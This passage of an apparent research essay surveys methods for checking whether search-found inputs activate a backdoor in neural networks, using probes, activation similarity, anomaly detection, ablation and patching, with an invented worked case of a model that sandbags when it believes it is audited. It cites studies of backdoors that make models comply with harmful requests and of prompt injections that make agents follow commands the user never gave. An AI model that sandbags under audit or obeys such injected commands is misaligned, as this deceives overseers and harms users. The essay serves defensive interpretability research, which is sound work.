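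Even the standard search's alignment is hard to interpret, because the paper measures it so close to the output. The paper reports that the backdoor direction strongly raises the target class's final score and barely affects the other classes. Any image with the target label therefore tends to align with the direction to some degree, including real members of that class. The paper hints at this when it describes clean images' activations as spread only thinly along the direction once images of the target class are removed.

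The same problem affects the interpolation test. If a shift raises only the target's score, the log-odds of the target class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, grow linearly with α. A probability of 7% corresponds to log-odds of −2.59, and 90% to 2.20. A line through these points at α = 0 and α = 0.6 reaches 5.39 at α = 1, a probability of 99.5%. This calculation is approximate because the reported values are averages over images, but it matches the result well. A direction pointing from clean images towards real members of the target class could produce much the same curve. The test shows that moving along the direction is enough to produce the label, but not that the direction belongs to the backdoor. Repeating it with the direction for real members, and at an earlier layer, would be more informative.

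The most useful missing control is the same search run on a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues trained such networks but report testing them only with the original triggers, which produced the target label about as often as chance. This confirms that the original triggers depend on the backdoor, but not that the optimised images do. Image classifiers without backdoors are well known to be vulnerable to targeted searches, so many of the searches might have succeeded anyway.

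With the smallest permitted changes to the pixels, the standard search succeeded on 97–99% of CIFAR-10 images for three kinds of backdoor and on 22% for a fourth. The training evidently affected how easily the search could reach the target class. But without the success rate for a clean network as a control, it is impossible to tell whether three of the backdoors made the class easier to reach or the fourth made it harder.

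Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, ran a control of this kind in a different setting. They studied game-playing and network-control agents, some of which had backdoors that an opponent could activate with a particular sequence of moves. They searched for sequences that made the agent fail. In a simulated contest between two humanoid figures, the search found a working trigger in 99.7% of runs against backdoored agents. When they ran the full procedure on agents without backdoors, it found no valid triggers in any environment. This is good evidence that the successes depended on the backdoors. However, they judged triggers only by the agent's behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether a found sequence activates the same mechanism as the trained trigger.

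A researcher can also take inputs found on the backdoored model and feed them to a clean copy. An input that works equally well there doesn't need the backdoor. If an input fails there, that is weaker evidence that it uses the backdoor, because an optimised input may depend on accidental details of the network it was optimised for. A new search on the clean copy helps to separate these cases. If it succeeds just as often, the model can be pushed to the output without a backdoor.

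Abad and colleagues may well be right that many of their images are alternative triggers, but their experiments are also compatible with a mixture of alternative triggers and ordinary adversarial images in unknown proportions.

### Trigger-activated change

A language model's activation reflects the question in the prompt as well as the trigger, and two prompts about chemistry may look similar for that reason alone. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove much of this influence by subtracting the activation for the same prompt without the trigger. Averaged over a set *D* of prompts, the difference is the trigger-activated change:

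$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

where *g(x, t)* is prompt *x* with trigger *t* applied, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The similarity of two triggers is the cosine of their changes:

$$\text{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2)=\frac{\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\cdot\text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)}{\lVert\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\rVert\,\lVert\text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\rVert}$$

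The method suits found inputs that can be attached to many questions, such as prefixes or suffixes, because averaging over the questions cancels much of what is specific to each one. If the search has rewritten the whole prompt, there is no obvious version without the trigger whose activations can be subtracted, so the researcher has to construct a matched one.

The cosine does not depend on the size of the change. An input that moves the activation in the same direction as the genuine trigger does, but only a tenth as far, has a cosine of 1 but may not affect the output. The researcher should also record how far the input moves the activation along the trigger's direction.

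Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of backdoors in language models. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Some triggers were inserted strings, such as "BadMagic". Others were a style, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, or a particular sentence structure. The researchers measured how each trigger changed the activations at the last token of 50 prompts. In the early layers, how similar the changes were depended on the kind of trigger. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and those from triggers of different kinds often had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

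All of the triggers led to similar answers, so Iwahana and colleagues checked whether this explained the similar activation changes. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two backdoors, each triggered by a different inserted string. For 4 of 99 prompts, the two triggers led to clearly different responses, such as a description of a program for one and code for the other. The activation changes on these prompts were still similar in the middle and later layers. However, four prompts are very few, and responses with different meanings can still have something in common, as in the program example, where both responses went along with the same harmful request.

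Their other control is closer to the problem of checking a found input. They used GCG to find a suffix that made the same model comply, and selected the 16 prompts on which the suffix and both triggers produced responses with nearly the same meaning. The activation changes from the two triggers were consistently more similar to each other than either was to the change from the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. This is encouraging evidence that activation similarity can reflect more than the output.

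It is less clear that the comparison detected a bypass. The suffix differed from the triggers in form and placement as well as in how it was found, and Iwahana and colleagues had no independent evidence of whether it engaged either backdoor. They had also trained the two backdoors into the model together, which may have made the backdoors unusually alike. A control, such as a GCG suffix optimised for an unrelated output, would show how much of the gap comes from optimisation itself.

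### What a match can identify

If different backdoors produce similar changes in activations, a match with the genuine trigger isn't enough to identify the backdoor. A candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the genuine trigger might be an alternative trigger for the backdoor under study, or it might activate a different backdoor with the same behaviour. To claim that it activates the backdoor under study, the researcher has to show that its activations are closer to the genuine trigger's than those of triggers for other backdoors are.

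Another experiment by Iwahana and colleagues suggests that what the backdoors share is tied to the behavior they produce. They added a second backdoor, with a trigger they chose, to a model that already had one, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing the new trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this also reduced compliance with harmful requests containing the original trigger, an inserted string, from 84% to 1%. Training on refusals without any trigger reduced it only to 58%, so extra safety training alone does not explain the effect. When the second backdoor made the model insult the user instead of complying with harmful requests, removing it hardly affected the original backdoor.

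The shared part therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, perhaps on whatever switches the model from refusing to complying, which is different from recognising a trigger. Similarly, if a found input produces activations like the audit trigger's in the later layers of a sandbagging model, the two may share only a mechanism for giving wrong answers on purpose, and the found input may not activate "I am being audited". An instruction to answer wrongly can serve as a control. If its activations match the audit trigger's as closely as the found input's do, the match is no evidence for the audit concept in particular.

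The following patterns apply when the researcher has compared the candidate with genuine triggers at several layers and calibrated the scores with optimised controls.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High from the early layers onwards | Wording close to the genuine trigger |
| Low at first, then high from the middle layers, and above inputs with the same output | An alternative trigger |
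| High in the middle layers, but no higher than other backdoors or instructions with the same effect | A shared mechanism for the behaviour |
| Low until just before the output | A bypass |

These patterns are guides rather than proofs, since a match in the middle layers can still involve features that the output doesn't depend on.

### Whether the output arose for its usual reason

The comparisons so far need examples of the mechanism in question. When a researcher has only examples of normal behaviour, it is still possible to measure how far a new input departs from them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tried this on models that had learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The detector first learns the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a set of features on trusted examples. The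 covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The anomaly score of a new input with features *x* is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This distance scales each departure by how much the feature normally varies. If one feature normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one with a standard deviation of 10, a departure of 5 contributes 5 in the first feature but only 0.5 in the second. Calculating the distance requires the inverse of Σ, which exists only if there are more trusted examples than features. A few hundred examples are therefore too few to use all of the thousands of numbers in an activation. The quirky-model detector avoids this problem by using one probe reading per layer.

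The test of this detector was also well designed. The trusted examples were easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and the detector had to separate hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. Both test sets were harder than the trusted examples, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting difficulty. Tests on optimised inputs need the same precaution. A small classifier could tell optimised images from photographs almost perfectly, and an anomaly detector fitted to ordinary text may likewise flag every text that a search produces, whether or not it activates the target concept. The distance is informative only if it differs clearly between candidates and optimised controls.

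The broader idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag an output that arose for an abnormal reason, even if nobody can describe the reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, attributes the idea to a 2022 proposal by Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the task using a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. A detector must distinguish new outputs that come from the mechanisms at work in that set from those that come from different ones.

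What an anomaly means depends on the trusted set. If the set contains ordinary questions and answers, both a bypass and an alternative trigger should look abnormal, and the detector can't tell them apart. If it contains genuine triggers, an alternative trigger should look more normal than a bypass, although its unfamiliar wording may still increase its distance from the set. A researcher can fit one detector to genuine triggers and another to innocent wrong answers, and check which set the candidate is closer to.

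Activations are also an imperfect guide to mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current sparse-autoencoder methods identify active latents but not active mechanisms, because a network's parameters implement its mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* therefore uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the model's training on one input would change its output on another. The estimated influence is strong when the model uses the same parameters in the same way for both inputs. In principle, this could distinguish inputs that produce similar activations but rely on different parts of the network.

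*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried several features that reflect what the output depends on. One estimates how much ablating each activation would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The detector then flags unusual patterns in these estimated effects instead of unusual activations. For an input found by search, such a pattern comes closer than cosine similarity to showing that the model uses the representation. But the effects are approximated from gradients, and a similar estimate was misleading for the last-layer latents in Gaperon.

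## Intervening to test whether the output depends on the representation

Even when an input found by search produces a representation that closely matches a genuine trigger's, the model's output may not depend on that representation. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the representation while the model is running and see whether the answers change.

### Readable but unused

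A probe can read a concept at a point where nothing later in the network depends on it. Later layers may ignore the direction the probe reads, they may use another copy of the information, or the probe may be picking up a leftover from the words of the prompt. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the nested structure, and which bracket was the last one still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the networks' performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse.

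Probes can also miss information that the output depends on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, patching the object positions in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count easily from the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

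Good controls on a probe don't show that the model's output depends on the representation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) requires a probe's reading to reverse when a minimal edit to the question reverses the right answer, and random directions to stay at chance. Readings that meet both conditions can still match the evidence much more often than the model's "Yes" or "No" answers do.

A single probe can use both features that the model relies on and features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features changed 6% of outputs when only the probe relied on them, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

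The effect of an intervention can also depend on the layer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a shop's customer assistant and then sent queries, some of which told the model to abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, a probe detected these attacks with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but replacing the activation with one from runs in which the model resisted the attack had little effect before layer 19 of 36. A probe at layer 10 would therefore have detected the attacks accurately but given little information about what the model was going to do.

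### Ablation, patching and exchange

Each test below needs a concept direction *v*, scaled to length 1, and a layer and token position chosen beforehand. In the formulas, *x* is the activation at that layer and position from the candidate input, *y* is the one from a neutral input, and *g* is the one from a genuine trigger.

Ablation replaces the candidate's reading on the direction with *m*, the average reading on neutral inputs:

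$$x'=x-(v\cdot x-m)\,v$$

The model then continues from $x'$. If the candidate made the model sandbag and the ablation brings back the right answers, the wrong answers needed that part of the activation. Setting the reading to zero is simpler, but zero may itself be an unusual value. The effect is often partial, so the researcher should measure how much of the lost accuracy *a* returns over many questions:

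$$R=\frac{a_{\text{ablated}}-a_{\text{candidate}}}{a_{\text{neutral}}-a_{\text{candidate}}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 85% with neutral inputs, 25% with the candidate, and 73% with the candidate after ablation. Then *R* is 48/60, or 0.8.

Patching tests whether the representation can produce the output in a run that would otherwise go differently. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the second one again with an activation from the first in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the answer in the new prompt. To test a concept rather than a whole activation, the researcher transfers only the candidate's reading into the neutral run:

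$$y'=y+(v\cdot x-v\cdot y)\,v$$

The complementary patch transfers everything except that reading:

$$y''=x-(v\cdot x-v\cdot y)\,v$$

If $y'$ produces wrong answers and $y''$ doesn't, the effect comes from the concept direction. Patching the whole activation is a much less specific test, because near the end of the network it may transfer the finished answer.

An exchange swaps the readings of the candidate and the genuine trigger in both runs:

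$$x'=x+(v\cdot g-v\cdot x)\,v,\qquad g'=g+(v\cdot x-v\cdot g)\,v$$

If both inputs still make the model sandbag after their readings are swapped, the readings are interchangeable at that point, as they must be if both inputs act through the same route. But the sandbagging would also persist if the direction had no effect, or if the two readings were almost equal before the swap. The result is therefore evidence of a shared route only if putting the neutral reading into either run restores the right answers.

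Swapping several directions, or the whole activation, makes the exchange more demanding. Using different questions in the two runs also helps, such as one whose right answer is A and one whose right answer is C. If the activations carry only a disposition to sandbag, the model should still give each question a wrong answer specific to that question. If each run instead outputs the other run's letter, the activation already contained the answer, and the researcher should repeat the swap at an earlier layer.

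| Test | Positive result | Supports | Can also happen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in the candidate's run | The output disappears | Necessity | The direction carries the output itself, or the edit damaged the model |
| Patch into a neutral run | The output appears | Sufficiency | The patch opened a path that the model doesn't normally use |
| Exchange with a genuine trigger | Both inputs keep their effect | Interchangeability | The direction has no effect |

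A representation can be necessary for an output without being sufficient to produce it. With the German trigger in Gaperon, removing latents stopped the switch, but adding one never caused it.

### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt the output, so every test needs comparison interventions. One obvious control is to change the activation by the same amount along a random direction. Ablating a random direction usually changes the activation too little, because in a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given activation. The concept direction could then seem special just because ablating it changes the activation more. If ablating the concept direction moves the activation by 7 units, the control should also move it by 7 units.

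Random directions are a weak control because the network may be insensitive to most of them. Directions for unrelated concepts are stricter controls. Average activations from inputs that lack the concept are also stricter, as Wen and colleagues found for attacks disguised as stories or role-play. Replacing the activation with the average from runs in which the model had resisted open attacks reversed 96.5% of its compliant answers. Random noise of the same size had no such effect, but the average from harmless questions reversed 42.1%. If they had compared only with noise, the whole effect would have looked specific to resistance.

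Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, ran a fuller set of controls. They studied how agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, respond when a document or message contains a command that the user never gave. They computed a direction as the difference in average activations between runs where the agent followed such commands and runs where it didn't, then lowered the activations along that direction in new runs of Qwen-2.5-7B.

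Without the edit, the unwanted commands succeeded in 84.4% of 96 runs. Editing the last token before the agent's next action reduced this rate to 31.3%, and editing the inserted text reduced it to 28.1%. Applying the same edit to a random token left the rate at 83.3%. The agent still completed 95.8% of ordinary tasks, so the edit didn't stop it from working in general. In another 240 runs, editing with the matching direction lowered the success rate of the commands from 34.6% to 21.2%. Using a random direction, using a direction for a related concept, or editing at an early layer left the rate near 34.6%.

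They also swapped whole activations between runs that followed the command and runs that resisted it. Inserting an activation from a run that followed the command into resisting runs raised their success rate to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered the rate to 15.2% in runs that had followed the command. But whole activations contain much besides the concept, so these swaps show where changes affect the behaviour but not which part of the activation matters.

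A researcher who intervenes on a candidate input should also apply the same intervention to genuine triggers. If ablating the audit direction doesn't restore right answers on genuine triggers, its failure to do so on the candidate isn't evidence about the candidate. An intervention can fail because the direction or average was poorly chosen. With 600 attacks hidden in retrieved documents, Wen and colleagues found that the average from the resisting runs reversed 43.3% of compliant answers, the same share as random noise. In a smaller pilot with the same kind of attack, an average from that pilot's own resisting runs reversed at most 15.9%, but one from a cleaner set of open attacks reversed 95.5%. Without that comparison, the researchers could easily have concluded that these attacks worked by a different mechanism.

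### Directions that carry the output

Ablation can remove an output because the direction contains the output rather than the concept behind it. At the last layer, the effect on the preference for wrong answer B over right answer A is easy to calculate:

$$\text{change in logit difference}=-(v\cdot h-m)\,(w_B-w_A)\cdot v$$

Here *h* is the final activation, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the output weights of the two answers. If the reading is 6 above its neutral average and $(w_B-w_A)\cdot v$ is 0.5, the ablation reduces the preference for B by 3 however that preference arose, so it would work equally well on a bypass.

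Another experiment by Yu and colleagues may be an example. They used a direction that separated commands the model should carry out from the same commands presented as text to summarise. A probe could still detect this distinction when they reversed its link with quotation marks between training and testing. They then transferred only the reading on this direction within 100 pairs of ordinary requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. At layers 18 to 22, the model switched tools in 82–98% of cases. When they transferred everything except that reading, it switched in only 4–7%.

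This result is not strong evidence that the model uses the distinction to choose a tool, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions and so did not differ on it. The direction still carried about four fifths of the effect of the whole activation, most likely because it also contains information about the next action. Carrying out a command and summarising it lead to different actions. Yu and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to an edit along the direction, not as a test of the distinction alone. The direction also did little against unwanted commands in the 240 runs mentioned earlier.

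An audit direction from a sandbagging model could have the same flaw, because the audit logs in the model's training data always preceded wrong answers. The researcher can check by ablating the direction on inputs that tell the model to answer wrongly but don't suggest an audit. If this restores the right answers there too, the direction probably carries the intention to answer wrongly, or the wrong answer itself. Taking the direction from an earlier layer may help. Building it from a version of the model without the backdoor may also help, if the direction still works in the backdoored model.

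### Outputs that survive ablation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the output doesn't depend on a representation because removing the representation changes little. Some networks contain backup components, which do little until another component fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which dormant backup behaviour caused patching to miss important components. It also mentions backup attention heads in GPT-2 that act much like the heads that normally copy a name into the answer.

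Suppose one component adds 4 to the preference for the wrong answer and a backup adds nothing. When the researcher removes the first component, the backup starts to add 3. The preference falls only from 4 to 3, so the first component appears to contribute 1 instead of 4. The researcher can expose the backup by holding later components at the values they had in the unedited run, or by removing both components together. Patching the representation into a neutral run to test sufficiency also helps, because the result doesn't depend on what happens when the representation is missing.

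Information can also return from other token positions. When Yu and colleagues edited a single position at layer 24 instead of layer 20, the unwanted commands succeeded in 54.2% of runs rather than 31.3%. Most of the rise came from runs with at least three steps, where the rate went from 38.6% to 84.1%. Editing the whole span of external text at layer 24 brought the overall rate down to 32.3%, and repeating the edit at layers 20 and 22 brought it to 27.1%. These results are consistent with the model retrieving information from the text again at later layers, although Yu and colleagues did not identify the components responsible.

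A concept may also occupy several directions at once. With *k* directions at right angles to each other as the columns of a matrix *V*, ablation becomes

$$x'=x-VV^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

where μ is the average neutral activation. In Wen and colleagues' main model, a patch restricted to one direction reversed 33.3% of compliant answers. Four directions reversed 63.1%, eight reversed 81.0%, and the whole activation of 2,560 numbers reversed 90.5%. A researcher who tested only one direction would have missed most of the effect.

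Intervening on more directions can also disrupt the model more, so the random control must use the same number of directions. In a version of the test that patched averages, eight learned directions reversed 85.7% of compliant answers, while eight random directions with matched strength reversed 38.1%. The learned directions were clearly better, but reporting only the first figure would have exaggerated their advantage.

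### Activations the network never produces

Patching combines parts of two activations, and the combination may be one that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that all natural activations for a class lie within a distance *r* of its centre. One natural activation lies at (*r*, 0) from the centre and another at (0, *r*). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which lies at a distance of

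$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt{2}$$

or about 41% beyond the natural limit.

Grant and colleagues measured three common interventions, including patches along a difference of means and reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. This can be harmless, for example if the unusual part lies in directions that later layers ignore. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, because that pathway may produce the output the researcher predicted or change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether the departure matters therefore depends on the claim being tested.

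An optimised input may produce an abnormal activation even before patching. If the candidate's reading is three times the highest reading on ordinary text, transferring it pushes the neutral run far outside the normal range along the direction. The researcher should repeat the patch with the reading capped at a typical value for genuine triggers. If the wrong answers appear only without the cap, they are weak evidence of what the representation does in normal use. Increasing the reading in small steps, as Abad and colleagues did between clean and triggered images, shows the level at which the output changes.

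The researcher also needs to check whether the altered activation resembles natural ones. One way is to compare its distance from the nearest natural activations with the usual distance between natural activations. A small distance suggests that it does but doesn't prove it, because a few directions can strongly affect the output while adding little to the total distance.

### The subspace-patching illusion

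Makelov and colleagues describe a case in which patching gives a perfect result along the wrong direction. Their example is a network that takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first value is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

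Now suppose we patch along the direction $v=(1/\sqrt2,\;1/\sqrt2,\;0)$, which has no $h_3$ component, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
2. The readings on *v* are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so they differ by $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Adding that difference along *v* changes the second run's values by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1).
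4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The disconnected value supplied the difference between the runs, and the dormant value turned that difference into a change in the output. The output is still what the researcher would expect if *v* stored the input. Ablation doesn't expose the mistake. If the neutral average comes from runs with input 1, ablating *v* in the run with input 5 gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, which also matches the researcher's prediction. Passing both tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same flaw in a direction can produce both results.

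Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The model correctly continues with "Mary", and it relies on a signal about which name came first. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching along it has the predicted effect. They searched the residual stream and an MLP layer where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. Their score is the fall in the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of its original size. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

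| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| After removing the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and patching the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. Every part of the residual stream can affect something later in the model, so for the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three important attention heads don't read. That direction kept nearly all of its effect. They also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the search can create an effect where the model stored nothing.

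In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information, and that natural activations will usually vary in directions that later weights don't use, so a sound direction can include a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the check to $h_3$. The part of its direction that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the one direction that everyone accepts.

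That figure depends on the vector's length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, so the patch moves the activation only a fifth of the way. Scaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5 and $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make the discrepancy worse. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after scaling, and without scaling it gives 2.6, a better result than that of $h_3$. The check therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, whose output weights read only a single direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the roles in the example are artificial, since a rotation of the hidden values would make the illusory direction the faithful one, so the argument has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2.

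Wu and colleagues object to the score because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the score, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with this effect could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support the view that the signal is spread over several components. No single attention head in the relevant layer could carry it, and the two most important heads together gave the predicted answer in less than 20% of cases.

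The two groups disagree less about where the signal is. Wu and colleagues got the predicted answer in 70% of cases with a direction in the residual stream and in 4% with one in the MLP layer, close to the original results. They also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and such a direction may only insert the other answer.

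The disagreement over the word matters little for testing an optimised input. A direction found by maximising the effect of a patch is itself the product of a search, so its success on the examples used in that search is weak evidence. The researcher should instead take the direction from a probe or a difference of means, or test a learned direction on new questions and new triggers. Patching the whole component also helps, because an effect that appears when patching one direction but vanishes when patching the complete activation probably depends on an unnatural combination. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such errors in the residual stream, since every update at a token position passes through it.

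## Reaching a verdict from several readings: a worked case

Probes, similarity scores and interventions can give conflicting results for the same input. The example below, including its numbers, is invented. It follows three inputs from the search to a verdict.

### The three inputs and their readings

A language model with 40 layers has a backdoor, like those in ContextBench, that makes it answer science questions badly when it represents itself as being audited. Its accuracy is normally 90%, but falls to 30% after a genuine trigger, a system log announcing an audit. A search for inputs that cause wrong answers finds three texts, each of which lowers accuracy to 30% when placed before the questions.

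- Input A is a fluent notice that an outside body is auditing the session.
- Input B tells the model to recite the alphabet.
- Input C is a nonsense string, "tuv crom pelican ost =; ninth".

The researcher builds a difference-of-means probe for "I am being audited" at layer 26, and compares whole activations with those of genuine triggers at layer 16. Both instruments read the last token before the answer, and the search used neither. To make their scores comparable, the researcher rescales each reading *r* so that optimised controls average 0 and genuine triggers average 1:

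$$\text{score}=\frac{r-\bar r_{\text{controls}}}{\bar r_{\text{triggers}}-\bar r_{\text{controls}}}$$

If controls average 2 on the probe and genuine triggers average 12, a reading of 11 gives a score of 0.9. On both instruments, controls rarely score above 0.3 and genuine triggers rarely score below 0.7. The researcher then ablates the probe's direction at layer 26 while the model answers 500 questions, and repeats the test with random edits of the same size.

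| | Genuine triggers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Probe score, layer 26 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Similarity, layer 16 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy after ablation | 86% | 85% | 32% | 78% |
| Accuracy after a random edit | 34% | 35% | 31% | 36% |

Ablation returns 55 of the 60 points of accuracy that A removed, or 92%. The figures for B and C are 3% and 80%.

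### Input A engages the concept

A's probe score shows that an audit representation is readable at layer 26, but the word "auditing" alone might make it so. The similarity at layer 16 shows that, well before the output, the model was processing the notice much as it processes audit logs. Ablation shows that the wrong answers depended on the audit direction, since random edits of the same size hardly helped. Ablation raised accuracy only to 85%, not 90%, but it reached only 86% with genuine triggers too, so the edit itself probably lowers accuracy by a few points. Together, these results justify the verdict that A engages the concept, that the wrong answers depend on it, and that A shares a route with genuine triggers from about layer 16.

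The verdict would be wrong if the direction represented official notices in general. One test is to add a sentence to both A and genuine audit logs saying that no audit is taking place. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did something similar with a model they had trained to add the sign "§" to its answers whenever it judged that it was being evaluated. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers. Telling the model that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced this to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment only reduced it to 98.3%, so the denial has to be explicit. If the denial restored accuracy after genuine audit logs but not after A, the model would not be treating A as an audit.

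The claim of a shared route also needs a transfer test, because a component can pass several weaker tests without carrying the content attributed to it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from a model that adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating a group of attention heads damaged the answers, and probes could decode the task from heads selected this way. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. But patching that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while patching in an activation from a subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch carried general context rather than addition. For input A, the matching control is a patch from a maintenance log. If that patch lowers accuracy in a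 neutral run as much as a patch from A does, the effect does not come from the audit concept.

### Input B bypasses the concept

B scores close to the controls on both instruments. The same instruments detect genuine triggers, so the low scores are evidence that B does not activate the intended representation. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 32% is about 4 points, so the rise from 30% is too small to interpret. The model's responses also contain the alphabet instead of an answer, a kind of bypass that Graham and colleagues found.

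The ablation is weaker evidence for this verdict than it seems. Ablation moves an activation only as far as the activation's reading differs from the neutral average, so it moves B's activation about a tenth as far as a genuine trigger's. Accuracy would therefore have hardly changed, whatever was causing the wrong answers. A better test is to give B to a copy of the model without the backdoor. If accuracy stays near 90% there, the bypass verdict is in doubt.

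Adding random noise is another test, because it can disrupt sandbagging and reveal a hidden ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that noise consistently improved the performance of sandbagging models, including password-locked ones. For most combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the trials improved the sandbagging model by more than any trial improved the same model when it was not sandbagging. If noise larger than the random edits in the table restored B's accuracy, the researcher would have to consider that B suppresses an ability as well as changing the task.

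A low score could also mean that the probe doesn't detect the form the concept takes here. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes built on the original model before it was trained to use the sign. The best had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks when read at the best position. B's verdict would change if a probe trained on a different form of audit gave a high score and ablating that probe's direction restored the answers.

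### Input C starts the later state by another route

The probe and the ablation suggest that C activates the audit representation, while the similarity score suggests that it doesn't. The readings come from different layers, so all of them can be correct. At layer 16, C looks like any other optimised text. By layer 26, the audit direction is strongly active and most of the wrong answers depend on it. The simplest explanation is that C activates the later part of the backdoor mechanism without the processing that normally detects an audit in a log.

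C is therefore an alternative trigger for only the later part of the mechanism. The evidence does not show that the model "believes it is being audited", because the state at layer 26 may be one that normally follows recognition, such as a disposition to answer wrongly. Accuracy after ablation is 8 points lower with C than with genuine triggers, perhaps because the string also confuses the model a little.

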